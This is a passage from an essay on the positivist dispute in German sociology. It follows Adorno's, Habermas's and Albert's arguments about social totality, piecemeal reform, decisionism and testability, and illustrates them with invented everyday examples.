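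Adorno also agreed with sociologists who found that workers' parties tend to become bureaucratic. Some of them explained this by the nature of organisations in general, but he thought the main cause was the opponents these parties faced. To win anything for its members from large, well-organised opponents, a party has to become large and well organised itself. If he was right, people who try to change a society may have to copy some of what they oppose to be effective.

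### Contradictions that better knowledge does not remove

Popper called a clash between theory and observation a problem. If a planet is not where a theory predicted, for example, an astronomer can remove the clash by correcting the theory or the measurement. Adorno replied that society is itself a problem, because it both keeps its members alive and threatens them with ruin. This contradiction remains even when researchers have made no mistake.

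Adorno's example was section 243 of Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821), which he called the oldest sociological model of such a contradiction. Hegel described how wealth grows as trade links people's needs and producers find more general ways of meeting them. The same development divides work into narrow tasks, which leads to the "dependence and distress" of the class tied to those tasks.

Suppose that village shoemakers each make whole shoes for their neighbours. As trade expands, a merchant can sell one kind of boot in a hundred towns, and it pays him to hire people who each do a single job. One cuts soles all day and another punches eyelets. Together they make many more boots. But the man who punches eyelets no longer practises a trade he could live on. He needs the merchant's wages, and the merchant can replace him with anyone with a week's training. The division of labour produced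 both the merchant's wealth and the worker's dependence, without anyone cheating or miscalculating.

Two sections later, Hegel considered remedies for poverty and found a difficulty with each. If others support the poor, they live without working, which offends their sense of independence. If someone provides them with work, output rises, but the original problem was too many goods for the available buyers. Adorno did not quote this passage at Tübingen, but it supports him better than the one he chose, because here the process that caused the harm also obstructs the remedies.

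Reform and economic growth have since done more than Hegel's argument would suggest. Freyenhagen (2014), in *Adorno's Politics*, notes that Adorno thought Marx's prediction of growing poverty among workers was false, at least for the industrial West. Adorno thought that workers had become less free even as they became better off. On his account, the distress that Hegel described had eased while the dependence remained. Popper could fairly claim the reduced distress as progress. Whether dependence has also lessened is harder to judge, because a worker with savings, a union and unemployment insurance is less dependent than one without them, though both still need someone to hire them.

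Popper used the word "problem" to mean a question for researchers, while Adorno also used it to mean something wrong with the world. Adorno expected critics to accuse him of using the word in two senses, and he answered that he disputed the separation between them. He said that researchers who cut off their questions from real troubles make a fetish of science.

This answers only part of the objection. A critical rationalist can consistently say that the division of labour makes a society richer and some of its members more dependent. The two statements are compatible, even though they conflict with people's hopes. Adorno therefore claims more than the example needs when he calls this a contradiction. His practical point does not depend on there being a contradiction, because even a perfect description of the boot trade would leave the man who punches eyelets just as dependent.

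### Why Adorno thought no experiment could show the whole

At Tübingen, Adorno said that probably no experiment could convincingly demonstrate that each social phenomenon depends on the totality, because the totality shapes what an experimenter can observe and "can never itself be reduced to particular experimental arrangements".

Suppose researchers want to know whether workers worry less about losing their jobs when they have a say in management. They compare a factory that has a workers' council with one that doesn't, and find that workers in the first worry less. The result may be sound, but both factories sell in the same market and may lay people off when demand falls. The researchers cannot tell from the comparison how much worry this shared condition causes. For that they would need another society that had no labour market but was otherwise the same, and they could not find one,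 because a society without a labour market would differ in almost everything else too.

Adorno also objected to relying on observed facts alone because he thought that some social mechanisms can't be observed directly and that people need a theory to recognize them. For example, an employer and a worker who agree on the going wage seem to exchange equal values, but Adorno, following Marx, thought that such exchanges were unequal. If both sincerely told an interviewer that the wage was fair, Adorno would not have regarded their answers as a refutation.

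Adorno also claimed that the dependence of observable facts on the whole is "more valid" than any verifiable finding about a particular case. His argument does not establish this, because it explains only why one kind of evidence is missing, and the lack of an experiment cannot count in favour of a theory. This was one of Albert's main criticisms.

### From criticising theories to criticising society

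Popper wanted scientists to test a theory by trying to refute it. Adorno said that refutation is fruitful only as immanent criticism, which means judging something by its own claims. A critic who uses an outside standard can reject almost anything, and the people criticised can dismiss that standard more easily than one they use themselves.

A liberal society, for example, claims that its members are free and equal. A sociologist compares this claim with the contract between a large firm and a man who has no savings, and finds that the two do not match. If the claim were an ordinary hypothesis, the sociologist would correct it. But people also use it to justify the society's laws, so the mismatch counts against the society as well. The sociologist can then ask whether the inequality is an accident or comes from the way this society regularly works. Adorno argued that criticism of a theory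 must in this way become criticism of what the theory describes.

Adorno supported this with a remark from the end of Popper's paper, that we can criticise our theories rationally even though we cannot justify them. Adorno replied that this was "no less true for society" than for theories about it. In his view, critics do not need to draw up an ideal society first, because they can work towards an idea of a just one by examining where the present one contradicts itself. This brings him closer to Popper than either acknowledged. Popper also advised people to start with existing evils rather than a blueprint, though he relied on the testimony of those who suffer, while Adorno relied on a society's failure to be what it claims to be.

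Immanent criticism works best where people profess high ideals. It does little against rulers who openly despise equality. Even in a liberal society, people could remove the contradiction between an ideal and their institutions by giving up the ideal instead of changing the institutions. Adorno would then need some further reason for keeping the ideal.

Adorno described sociologists who abandon this kind of criticism as resigned. They accept the purposes that public and private administrators set and collect facts in service of the existing order. He thought that only someone who can imagine a different society can experience the present one as a problem.

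### What Adorno thought of reforms

Adorno's remarks on reform seem at first to conflict. In the harshest, from his late essay "Marginalia to Theory and Praxis" (available in English on e-skop), he wrote that reformism shares the blame for "the continued existence of the bad whole".

The remark comes at the end of a passage against revolutionary violence. Adorno thought some people might once have had reason to hope that violence would bring total change. After Nazism and Stalinism, he considered violence part of what needed changing, and he warned that supposedly radical politics would bring back the old terror. People who reject violence find themselves pushed towards reformism, which he did not trust either. He added that no rash action helps and that what would help is hidden. The only practice he called for was an effort to get out of barbarism, which he thought had already arrived with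 Auschwitz and Hiroshima.

Freyenhagen gives two reasons for Adorno's distrust of reform. Adorno believed, on broadly Marxist grounds, that modern society is structured so that it inevitably produces misery and tendencies towards total domination, and that piecemeal reforms do not threaten this structure. He also thought that people who make helpful suggestions become accomplices, because they make life more comfortable in a society that ought to change and give the impression that better administration could fix it.

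Yet in his 1968 lectures, published as *Introduction to Sociology*, Adorno warned his students not to belittle improvements within existing conditions for the sake of the structure of the whole. Doing so, he said, would disregard the interests of people alive now. Freyenhagen also allows that, on Adorno's view, reforms may help prevent the worst. Fleck goes further and reads Adorno's late theory as supporting both specific improvements and resistance to barbarism, rejecting the common opinion that it is resigned.

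These statements are compatible if Adorno thought reforms worth having but not enough. A shorter working day gives people several more free hours a week, and it would be heartless to refuse it because they still have to work for wages the rest of the time. Adorno denied only that such improvements would add up to a different society. Popper would have wanted evidence for this. Adorno relied more on his general theory than on the record of particular reforms, so readers who doubt the theory have little reason to share his low expectations.

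### A diagnosis without a programme

Marx expected industrial workers to change society because they suffered under it, could come to understand it, and had the power to transform it. According to Freyenhagen, Adorno believed that no group combined all three any longer. Those who understand society often owe their understanding to education and other privileges, and they lack the power to change it. Skilled workers may have the power, but they now have too much to lose and tend to protect their own position. The poorest people most need change but are least able to bring it about. Adorno saw no other group that could take the workers' place in the foreseeable future.

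Adorno had other reasons for pessimism. A revolution would need free and independent people to avoid ending in a new tyranny, and he thought modern society no longer produced them. Such a revolution would also need organisations, which tend to expand and lose sight of their original purpose.

If all this is true, it is hard to see how anyone could act on Adorno's theory. He names a cause that only a transformation of society could remove, then argues that nobody can carry out the transformation. His students noticed this problem, and in December 1968 socialist students handed out leaflets that called him "critical in theory, conformist in practice". The next month, students occupied the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, and Adorno called the police to remove them. Freyenhagen, who defends most of Adorno's political conduct, thinks Adorno seriously misjudged the situation that day.

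Adorno replied to his critics in *Resignation*, a radio talk broadcast in February 1969. They had accused him of resignation, a word he had applied eight years earlier to sociologists who no longer thought about society as a whole. In the English version that Telos Press quotes, he said the uncompromising critic who refuses to be "terrorized into action" is really the one who does not give up. He also thought that people who cannot tolerate thought without instructions for action are afraid because they suspect the thought is right.

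"Marginalia" contains his fuller defence. Adorno complained that activists answered every critical thought with the question of what to do, often before anyone had finished stating it. He compared this to demanding someone's passport. If people won't consider a thought until they see its practical use, they will consider only thoughts that suit the options already open to them. He also called action "pseudo-activity" when it has lost touch with what it is meant to change and its participants make up for this by taking it very seriously. His example was the student barricade, which he thought ridiculous against opponents who controlled nuclear weapons.

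Adorno also rejected the idea that theorists do nothing. He wrote that thinking is itself a form of practice, and that a theory may have its greatest effect when nobody designed it for use. He gave the example of atomic theory, which physicists did not develop as instructions for splitting the atom.

Adorno was right that a diagnosis can be true when no treatment exists. A doctor can correctly identify an incurable disease, and would be wrong to invent a cure to comfort the patient. But Adorno sometimes went further, writing in the same essay that only theory, if anything, could show how people might act without creating new oppression. Freyenhagen thinks this is too strong, and suggests that Adorno needed to say only that people should begin by studying how well-meant movements became oppressive. That would leave room for practical attempts, which Popper would have insisted on.

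Adorno gave one hint about where action might begin, but he did not identify specific places. He wrote that spontaneous action would have to target the weak spots of a hardened society, where pressure is already causing cracks, instead of striking at random.

Adorno's public work was more modest than his theory. According to Freyenhagen, through the 1950s and 1960s he gave radio and television talks on education, taught and examined future teachers, and wrote about their profession. He hoped schools could teach pupils to think critically and so make them less open to fascism. He refused to use propaganda for this purpose, at least in a democracy, because he thought people become independent only if others treat them as though they already are.

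## Habermas on what social techniques cannot reach

Adorno expected little from reforms, but he never showed in detail why reformers who test their measures should fall short. Jürgen Habermas, his former assistant, tried to do so in his 1963 paper "The Analytical Theory of Science and Dialectics". He took up Adorno's idea of society as a totality and asked how much reformers can achieve with social techniques. A social technique is a rule for reaching a given end, derived from a tested regularity. For example, if researchers find that weak readers improve in smaller classes, a school board that wants better readers can reduce class sizes.

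Habermas denied that a government could steer a society by collecting enough of such rules, though he did not dispute that they work or that administrators need them.

### System and totality

Both sides in the dispute had an idea of society as a whole. Empirical social scientists thought of it as a system, by which Habermas meant a set of variables linked by testable regularities, as in an economist's model where wages, prices and employment vary together. Adorno thought of it as a totality that forms its members, including the researchers who study it. Habermas thought nobody could define this distinction neutrally, so he described four differences between the two kinds of social science.

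The two approaches differ in how a theory relates to what it studies. Researchers who think in systems construct their concepts freely and keep those that yield correct predictions, which has worked very well in physics. Habermas thought the same freedom distorts the study of society, because people already have their own understanding of their lives before researchers study them. Suppose a sociologist defines "family contact" as the number of visits a month and finds that it falls steadily with distance. The finding may be correct, but the sociologist has counted visits made out of affection and visits made to protect an inheritance alike. Habermas wanted researchers to begin with what people take themselves to be doing and to refine their concepts from there.

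They also differ in what they accept as experience. Strict empirical researchers rely on controlled observations that any trained person could repeat, while Habermas also wanted to draw on what people learn about society by growing up and living in it. He accepted that a critical theory must not contradict controlled findings, but he refused to rule out ideas just because such findings could not check them. He added that his opponents also relied on an untested assumption, that society is a system of linked variables, which no number of confirmed regularities could prove. This is true but barely weakens their position, because they can treat the system as a working assumption and drop it when it stops being useful. Hans Albert soon asked when Habermas would drop his concept of totality.

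Popper and Habermas also disagreed about history. Popper held that there are no laws of history, because scientific laws apply at all times and historians only use them, often without noticing, to explain particular events. Habermas wanted laws that hold for a single epoch and shape everything in it, such as the way a capitalist economy develops. These laws work through what people think and intend, so a theorist has to compare how people see their situation with what they actually bring about. Habermas also thought that a theorist could recognise where a society was heading only by having some practical interest in its future. He did not explain how anyone could tell such a law from a series of events that happened to occur in that order, given that each epoch occurs only once.

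The remaining contrast, between science and practice, contains his argument about reform.

### Why a collection of techniques is not a policy

The argument takes up barely two pages of the essay. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Researchers can derive a social technique from a regularity only if they can isolate the quantities involved and the same sequence keeps recurring.
2. Societies do not behave like this as a whole. Their parts depend closely on one another, and their history does not repeat itself.
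3. Techniques therefore reach only partial relations, such as the one between class size and reading. The more closely a matter depends on others, the less anyone can control it with techniques.
4. A government with a planned policy has to choose among many separate techniques and combine them, and no technique includes instructions for doing this.
5. The government therefore needs an analysis of the whole society, including how it came to be as it is and what its members could make of it by acting together.

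Habermas claimed that his opponents had to accept the conclusion "even by positivistic standards", and he thought Popper had already done so. In the last chapter of *The Open Society*, Popper wrote that history has no meaning but that people can give it one. He allowed historians to use general interpretations, which he compared to searchlights that people point at the past to light up what matters for their own problems. Nobody can strictly test such an interpretation, because the point of view behind it also guides the choice of facts.

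So Popper's reformers also have a view of society as a whole. Habermas objected that they had merely chosen it. He wanted to justify such a view from society's own contradictions, so that it would not depend on the preferences of whoever held it.

### The charge of decisionism

This objection is part of Habermas's wider charge of decisionism, the view that people can only choose their ultimate ends and cannot justify them rationally. Popper did not intend to be a decisionist, but Habermas thought Popper's theory of knowledge left him no alternative.

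Popper separated facts from decisions. He argued that people make social norms and can change them, unlike the law of gravity, and that no collection of facts proves a norm is right. Habermas agreed that people cannot derive norms from nature. But he objected that if only empirical science counts as knowledge, and science cannot settle which ends to pursue, then people cannot discuss ends rationally. Elsewhere, in a line that Albert quoted in his reply, he wrote that economy in choosing means has a drawback, "an unconstrained decisionism in the selection of the highest goals".

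Habermas pointed to similar views in Jean-Paul Sartre, for whom the decision was a matter of personal existence, and Carl Schmitt, a jurist who had supported the Nazis and who made politics depend on choosing an enemy. Habermas knew that Popper recoiled from such conclusions, but thought Popper had escaped them only by professing a "faith in reason". Popper had argued that nobody can convince a person who does not care about arguments, so people must adopt a rational attitude before any argument can affect them. When Habermas quoted Popper's sentence about this, he added in brackets that people adopt the attitude by "an arbitrary decision".

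The word "arbitrary" is Habermas's. In the same chapter, Popper advised people to examine what follows from each attitude before committing themselves, so that they decide with open eyes rather than blindly. He admitted only that reason cannot prove its own authority to someone who rejects it, not that one ultimate aim is as good as another. Habermas's charge does expose a gap that Cornelissen also found, because Popper never worked out how citizens could criticise their aims.

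Habermas also used Popper's own work to try to show that norms enter into science itself. Popper had argued that no observation can prove even the statement "here is a glass of water". The words "glass" and "water" imply how these things will behave in any number of future cases, and nobody can check them all. Scientists therefore have to agree to accept the statement, much as jurors agree on what happened. Habermas replied that jurors can do this only because they already understand what a trial is for, and that scientists likewise need a shared understanding of what counts as a successful result.

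He traced this understanding to work. People have always had to know which actions produce which results to survive, so they agree easily about whether a technical rule has succeeded. He thought this agreement comes so easily that scientists forget that an interest in control guides their research. He connected the mechanics of Galileo's time with its workshops, where employers were dividing manual work into simple operations.

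If this is right, social scientists who copy the natural sciences will produce knowledge suited to controlling people, even though citizens also need to decide how to live together. But people can use knowledge for purposes its producers never had. A trade union, for example, can take accident figures that a company collected to keep production running and use them to demand a say in how the factory operates.

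### Means that are also ends

Habermas found a more practical argument in the work of the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. Myrdal had criticised a scheme that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which an expert describes the present situation, the available means and a possible end. On this scheme, only the end involves a value judgment, so the expert can work out which means lead to it without saying whether anyone should want it.

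Habermas said that the scheme works only under three conditions. The means must be neutral, so that people care about them only for what they achieve. The side effects must not matter. And people must want the end for its own sake. Engineers can often assume that these conditions hold, but he thought that normally none of them holds in social policy.

The following example of the difficulty is invented, because Habermas did not work through a case. A ministry wants fewer old people to move into nursing homes. Its researchers find that families who receive a monthly allowance look after their parents at home for longer, so the ministry introduces the allowance. A woman gives up her job to care for her father, who stays in his house, and the ministry records a success.

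The allowance is not a neutral tool in this family. The daughter may feel that somebody has at last recognised her work, while her brother stops helping because she is "being paid for it". This ministry treats the loss of her job as a side effect, but the ministry of labour has spent years trying to keep women in employment. Even the purpose of the allowance is uncertain, because her father wants to stay at home for his garden, while the officials may want him there because a nursing home costs more. If they mainly want to save money, they should pay the smallest allowance that families will accept. If they care about his wishes, they should first ask whether he wants his daughter to wash and dress him. The researchers' finding is correct, but it does not help resolve any of these questions.

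Habermas accepted that researchers must isolate a few quantities to study anything, but he insisted that somebody must afterwards put back what they left out. Borrowing a distinction from the economist Paul Streeten, he said that practical questions call for programmes rather than predictions. A programme sets out how to get from one situation to another, and treats the means, ends and side effects as a package that people accept or reject as a whole.

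Habermas then acknowledged that governments can often use the results of social research without any such extra interpretation. He argued that this is possible because the researchers have already built a view of the problem into their work. In the case of the allowance, they counted admissions to nursing homes because they shared the ministry's idea of what was wrong. If they had started from the daughters' exhaustion, they would have measured something else. Even Weber, who defended value-free science, designed his types of city and administration around the question of how modern Europe had come about. Habermas had no objection to a guiding view itself, but he complained that researchers hide theirs, even from themselves, so that nobody criticises it.

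### What the argument proves

Popper could accept most of this. He and Habermas started from nearly the same premise, that societies are too complicated to control as a whole, but Popper concluded that reformers should take on less at a time, while Habermas concluded that they need to understand more.

The argument supports a modest reading of "an analysis of the whole society." The ministry in the example needs to know about women's jobs and pensions, wages in nursing homes, and who does the unpaid work in families. That is a good deal more than its study covered, but a research department could find it out. If the analysis had to cover every relation in a society, Popper's objection to studying totalities would apply, and nobody could ever act.

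Popper also did not think that reformers choose their guiding view arbitrarily. He said some interpretations of history conflict with the records, and others connect fewer facts than their rivals. Such interpretations cannot be tested the way a law of physics can, but people can give reasons for preferring one to another. Habermas needed to show that this kind of criticism is not enough and that he had a better kind, but the essay does not do so.

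Habermas also came close to Popper when he conceded that reformers can use exact findings to correct their techniques, their goals and their whole strategy. They can even learn that they were aiming for the wrong situation. This extends trial and error from means to ends. After hearing from enough exhausted daughters, the ministry could pay for short stays in nursing homes, credit carers with pension contributions, and stop treating every admission as a failure. It would take these steps separately but end up with a different aim as well as a different policy.

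Habermas shows that techniques alone cannot guide piecemeal reform, and that reformers who think they have no general view of society are relying on one they haven't examined. He does not show that piecemeal reform fails, because he did not compare successful reforms with unsuccessful ones.

The argument does raise a serious worry about which problems reformers choose. Officials will tend to work on faults that they can isolate and measure. A harm that falls between several ministries may be the responsibility of none, and years of successful reforms could leave it untouched. To show that this happens, Habermas had to identify such a harm and explain how it arises. In 1963 he said only that the proof of a dialectical approach would be "the expounded theory itself", and he spent much of the next two decades trying to provide that theory.

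### Radical reform

Habermas's own politics had meanwhile moved towards reform. During the student protests of the late 1960s, he accused the protesters of acting out revolutionary fantasies and provoking the authorities into violence. He spoke of "left-wing fascism", a phrase he later took back. He urged the students to use the freedom that liberal institutions gave them to pursue what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* calls a "radical reformism".

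Many on the left thought Habermas merely wanted to stabilise the existing order. According to the philosopher Gordon Finlayson in *Habermas's Legacy* (Logos, 2026), Habermas answered that piecemeal reform could be radical, and that under current conditions Marx's "ruthless critique of everything existing" had to take this form. He argued at the time that the classical conditions for a revolution had disappeared in the West, where the state now intervened to steady the economy.

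This was less of a reversal than it looks, since Habermas had never shown that gradual reform must fail. In an essay on the German student movement, he wrote that for gradual reform to be radical, reformers should pursue clear goals that the public has discussed, and should not turn back if the consequences prove incompatible with the existing economic order. Popper, too, left open how far a reform would have to go, but Habermas wanted reformers to consider from the start what it might do to the structure of society.

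### Crises that move from one sphere to another

In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas described the kind of harm his earlier argument depended on. Finlayson summarises the book's subject as the problems democratic governments inevitably face when they try to direct capitalist economies. Habermas thought that such governments can often prevent an economic crisis, but that the trouble may then reappear elsewhere.

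When a government rescues a failing company, it can turn an economic problem into a budget problem and then a political one. Suppose a shipyard with 5,000 workers is about to close, and the government keeps it open with borrowed money. The workers keep their jobs, as the government promised. Two years later it has to repay the loan. It depends on companies to invest, so it hesitates to tax them more heavily and cuts spending on schools instead. Parents who would once have seen a closed shipyard as a misfortune, like a bad harvest, now hold the government responsible for both the shipyard and the schools, and some of them stop trusting it.

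A reformer who compared expected and actual results only at the shipyard would have counted the rescue as a success. This is a better objection to piecemeal reform than anything in the 1963 essay, because researchers can trace how the trouble moved. They can check whether rescues of this kind push up debt and whether trust falls most where the government makes cuts. Popper could reply that reformers should check for effects in more places. That would be enough if they could then find a policy that avoided the trouble. But if every policy only moved it, the cause would be the government's dependence on private investment, which better checking would not remove.

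### Markets and administration in everyday life

*The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) adds a harm that reforms themselves can cause. Habermas now used "system" for two actual parts of society, the market economy and the state administration, as well as for a researcher's model. In these parts, money and official power coordinate what people do without requiring them to agree, as when a customer pays the price and leaves. Elsewhere, in what Habermas called the lifeworld, people have to reach an understanding by talking. Von Redecker's *Der Schulleiter ist nicht tot* (2026) lists family, civil society and education as parts of the lifeworld. She explains that it is the only area where people can, at least in principle, respond to moral claims, because it is the only one that communication holds together.

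Habermas thought that modern societies go wrong when markets and bureaucracies spread into the lifeworld and replace mutual understanding. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, and welfare law was one of his main examples.

The care allowance shows how this can happen even when a reform succeeds. To treat families equally, the office has to define care. It allows a set number of minutes for washing and for meals, and it assigns each old person a grade. An inspector visits, and the daughter keeps a log. The family used to settle who did what by talking or quarrelling about it, but now they arrange their days to fit the form. The money still leaves them better off, and Habermas never suggested that the state should abolish welfare rights. He thought that such rights protect people's freedom and can also restrict it.

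This is awkward for Popper's preference for general rules over official discretion. Here the general rule itself intrudes on the family, and an official with more discretion would probably ask even more questions. Changing the number of minutes would not help. Reformers could still try a different measure, such as a pension credit for all carers that requires no log, so the harm is not beyond reform. But they would have to notice the harm first, and they would not see it in the figures on nursing-home admissions.

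### What Habermas gave up

In 1963, Habermas wrote of an analysis that would let a whole society act as a single subject. By the 1980s he no longer expected this. He thought modern societies were too complex for their members to run everything by discussion, and he accepted that markets and administrations would go on working by their own rules, within limits that citizens were to enforce. ArtReview's *The Many Separations of Jürgen Habermas* (2026) describes the result as a world "divided in two, reconciled with being unreconciled".

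*Between Facts and Norms* (1992) sets out how the limits are supposed to work. According to Finlayson, its most radical claim is that there can be no genuine rule of law unless citizens can understand themselves as the authors of the laws they obey. For that, arguments that begin in civil society have to reach parliaments and become laws and policies. Müller (2026), in *What Jürgen Habermas leaves behind*, recalls an image that Habermas used for this. Citizens lay siege to parliament with their arguments, but they do not try to conquer it. (Müller wonders whether the metaphor should retire after the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021.)

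Popper would have recognised much of this, but Habermas asked for more than a comparison of expected and actual results. In his theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free discussion, which gives citizens a way to criticise the aims of a reform as well as its effects. This was his eventual answer to the problem of decisionism, and it replaced the hope of deriving the right aims from the course of history.

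Habermas died on 14 March 2026, aged 96, and the retrospectives disagreed about what his work had lost through the change. Demirović, in *Jürgen Habermas Was West Germany’s World-Spirit* (2026), argues that he moved from a theory of capitalism to a theory of modernity and lost interest in overcoming capitalist relations. This left him with continuous democratic correction of the damage that markets and welfare bureaucracies do. Demirović also thinks that the later theory lacked the concepts to explain economic and ecological crises. Social Europe's *Habermas’s Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy* (2026) notes that, after his death, other critics on the left attacked his radical reformism as insufficiently revolutionary.

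Von Redecker thinks the familiar picture of Habermas as a complacent liberal who betrayed critical theory is close to a caricature. She points out that he kept the Marxist principle that the forces of progress must already exist in actual history, but looked for them in communication instead of labour. She also sees his account of colonisation as continuing the Frankfurt School's long protest against treating living beings as things. The New Statesman's *Jürgen Habermas* (2019), written for his ninetieth birthday, reports that he still regarded domination by the latest form of capitalism as the main obstacle to the free use of reason.

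These judgments can be reconciled, because Habermas continued to blame capitalism for serious harm but stopped expecting anyone to replace it. Demirović's criticism is strongest where parliaments have little power. If investors can move their money abroad whenever a parliament taxes it, citizens may besiege that parliament successfully and still get nothing, because it cannot give them what they ask for.

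Habermas saw this difficulty and campaigned for a democratic European Union partly because investors would find it harder to escape a parliament that covers most of a continent. Müller writes that Habermas had imagined Europe as a counterweight to Anglo-American neoliberalism, and that the project was stalling. Habermas publicly endorsed Emmanuel Macron, who as French president pursued neoliberal policies and, in Demirović's words, met the Yellow Vest protesters with "brutal force". Demirović sees this as a sign of a failure that Habermas had to acknowledge in his last writings. Macron's presidency alone does not refute Habermas's theory of democracy, but the European democracy that was supposed to make democratic correction effective was itself an unfinished reform.

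## Albert's reply and whether claims about the whole can be tested

Hans Albert's "The Myth of Total Reason" (1964) attacked Habermas's 1963 essay long before Habermas wrote about economic crises and welfare law. The political quarrel depended on their argument, because if the worst ills come from society as a whole, as Adorno and Habermas believed, people need a way to find out whether this is true of any particular ill.

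### A concept that nobody could examine

Habermas had built his essay on the contrast between a system and a totality, but he explained totality mainly by saying what it was not. He said it was neither an organism that is more than the sum of its parts nor a class defined by listing its members, and that formal logic could not capture it. Albert found this suspiciously convenient, because critics cannot test a claim until they know what it means. A theorist who puts the main concept beyond analysis therefore also protects every claim that uses it, which Albert called an "immunization strategy".

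A theorist might hold that the totality makes people in cities lonely. Suppose rents then fall in one city, residents move less often, and surveys find less loneliness. The theorist can say that rents belong to the totality. If loneliness had risen, they could have said that lower rents left the totality untouched. Either result would fit the claim, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. To make the claim testable, the theorist would have to say in advance which relation produces the loneliness, for example that frequent moves make people lose touch with their neighbours.

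Adorno had remarked that no experiment could show how each social phenomenon depends on the whole. Albert thought the fault lay in the remark itself, because Adorno had explained neither totality nor the kind of dependence he meant. Albert suspected that it contained only the idea that "somehow everything is linked with everything else". Even if that is true, a researcher can't tell from it what to study. Adorno was more specific in his 1969 introduction, which described how competition forces people to obey the law of exchange. Albert's criticism applies less to that account, because economists can study what happens to firms that ignore their competitors' prices.

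Habermas had argued that his opponents could not test their concept of a system either. Albert replied that people test statements, not isolated concepts, and that a concept proves its worth if the statements that use it survive testing. He also wondered what Habermas would say if an opponent borrowed his defence and claimed that the concept of a system would prove itself correct as the theory unfolded.

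Albert and Habermas also disagreed about where theories should come from. Habermas wanted social scientists to start from the way people already understand their lives. Albert accepted this as a source of ideas but did not see why it should guarantee that they were right. Everyday experience includes inherited mistakes, and natural scientists had often made progress with theories that contradicted common sense. He thought Habermas wished to "give preference to pedigree over performance", which made dialectical social science look more conservative than critical. This criticism was not quite fair, because Habermas also wanted theorists to compare people's understanding with what they actually bring about, which can expose mistakes.

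### Whether science only serves control

Albert's second complaint was about Habermas's claim that an interest in technical control guides empirical science. Albert took this for instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for making predictions and do not describe the world. Popper had criticised that view at length, and Albert thought Habermas had ignored the criticism.

Albert had a simpler explanation of why science is useful. Researchers try to find out how things are connected, and when they come closer to the truth, other people can use what they find. Doctors who learned that mosquitoes spread malaria could recommend draining swamps. The discovery was useful, but this does not show that a wish to control mosquitoes decided what the doctors counted as true. Albert added that universities and similar institutions protect an independent interest in knowledge from the pressures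 of everyday life.

In his reply, "A Positivistically Bisected Rationalism" (1964), Habermas denied that he regarded theories as instruments and agreed that experiments can refute them. He was claiming that scientists look for regularities and test them by controlled intervention, so their results will lend themselves to technical use whether or not any scientist cares about that use.

Habermas also asked how Popper could explain the reliability of technology. If every theory may be false, it seems odd that people can depend on bridges and power stations for decades. He called this dependability a daily "plebiscite of functioning technical systems". He proposed counting an assumption as empirically true if it can guide action and has survived deliberate attempts to find errors in it.

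A critical rationalist can answer with the example of Newton's mechanics. Engineers still use it to build bridges, although physicists have shown that it gives wrong results at very high speeds. It is reliable for bridges because it is nearly correct under the conditions that matter there. A theory can therefore be useful without being true, and Albert had the stronger argument in this exchange. Habermas's suspicion is more plausible where researchers work for an administration, since the administration often decides which results they measure.

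### How an untestable whole can justify any policy

Albert's most serious charge was political. Popper allowed several interpretations of history, but Albert pointed out that anyone who wants history to justify a policy, as Habermas did, needs a single correct one. Habermas had given no method for finding it, so the theorist would still choose an interpretation and then present the choice as knowledge. Albert thought this was worse than an open decision because it discouraged discussion.

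Suppose one minister says the movement of history requires collective farms, and another says it requires family farms. If they said what harvests they expected, farmers and officials could compare those predictions with the results. If both insist that only someone who grasps the whole can judge, poor harvests will not settle the disagreement, and the minister with more power will probably get his way.

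Albert also appealed to recent history, saying that totalitarian rulers often welcomed dialectical interpretations of reality and disliked what Habermas called positivism. In Poland, when discussion became freer after Stalinism, Marxist philosophers had to debate the analytical philosophers of the Warsaw school. By Albert's account, the dialecticians' arguments collapsed "all along the line". The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who had been a Marxist, moved towards a more sober rationalism. Habermas had criticised this as a retreat, and Albert told him to first answer the arguments that had caused it.

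Tyrants' approval is weak evidence against a theory, since tyrants can also use accurate statistics. At Tübingen, Adorno had also condemned the same regimes. Albert made a stronger point when he anticipated the defence that such regimes had not practised true dialectics, and asked how anyone could recognise it. If its defenders can identify it only after seeing the consequences, their theory gives no protection against the next government that claims to have understood history.

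### Habermas's answer

Habermas's reply did not provide the definition of totality that Albert had asked for. This was disappointing, because the charge of immunisation had begun with the missing definition. Habermas presented most of the reply as a correction of four misunderstandings about science, and put off discussing the role of history and the criticism of ideology until he and Albert had cleared these up. But he made two arguments that Albert could not easily dismiss.

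One disagreement between Albert and Habermas was about what counts as a test. Albert accepted that theories could come from any kind of experience, but he relied on controlled observation, or something close to it, to test them. Habermas said that this decided in advance which meaning of validity mattered. People also learn from moral feelings, hardship and crises in their own lives, and he thought that suitable standards could turn such experiences into tests. His example was psychoanalysis, in which a patient repeats old conflicts in the relationship with the analyst and may come to understand them.

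The example was unlikely to persuade a follower of Popper, because Popper had used psychoanalysis as a standard case of a theory that can explain whatever happens. A patient who accepts an interpretation seems to confirm it, and the analyst can treat a rejection as resistance. But Habermas's general point does not depend on this case. If a housing office wants to know whether a new estate is a good place to live, it has to ask the tenants, and their sense of humiliation at an inspection is evidence even if no instrument can measure it. Popper, too, had relied on the testimony of people who suffer. The office still has to be able to discover that it was wrong about the estate, however.

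Habermas's second argument concerned the standards of criticism. He accepted Popper's view that nobody can strictly prove the rational attitude correct, but noted that Popper had defended it at length by describing its traditions and its consequences for public life. These are reasons, even though nobody can deduce the attitude from them. People can argue about standards in the same way and revise them as they argue. Habermas quoted Popper's later statement that we can learn about standards as well as facts.

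In this passage Habermas also described rational criticism as resolving disagreement in "a domination-free discussion". The participants aim at an agreement that nobody has forced on them and that they may later revise. This was an early version of his theory of valid norms. It partly answers Albert's political charge, because a government that silences its opponents cannot claim this kind of agreement, whatever it says about the whole.

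Habermas found the charge of immunisation strange, because he wanted to open the conditions of testing themselves to discussion. He preferred to call his approach a "flanking strategy", in which he had already positioned himself behind the positivist's back. He accused Albert of "pretending to be stupid" by refusing to understand anything an opponent had not translated into Albert's own language.

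Habermas's reply is amusing but incomplete. He answered the accusation that he wanted to restrict criticism, but he did not say what would make him give up a claim about the totality. People may reasonably ask whether controlled observation is the only good test, but anyone who rejects it for some claim still has to say what other test the claim could fail.

### Points that each side granted

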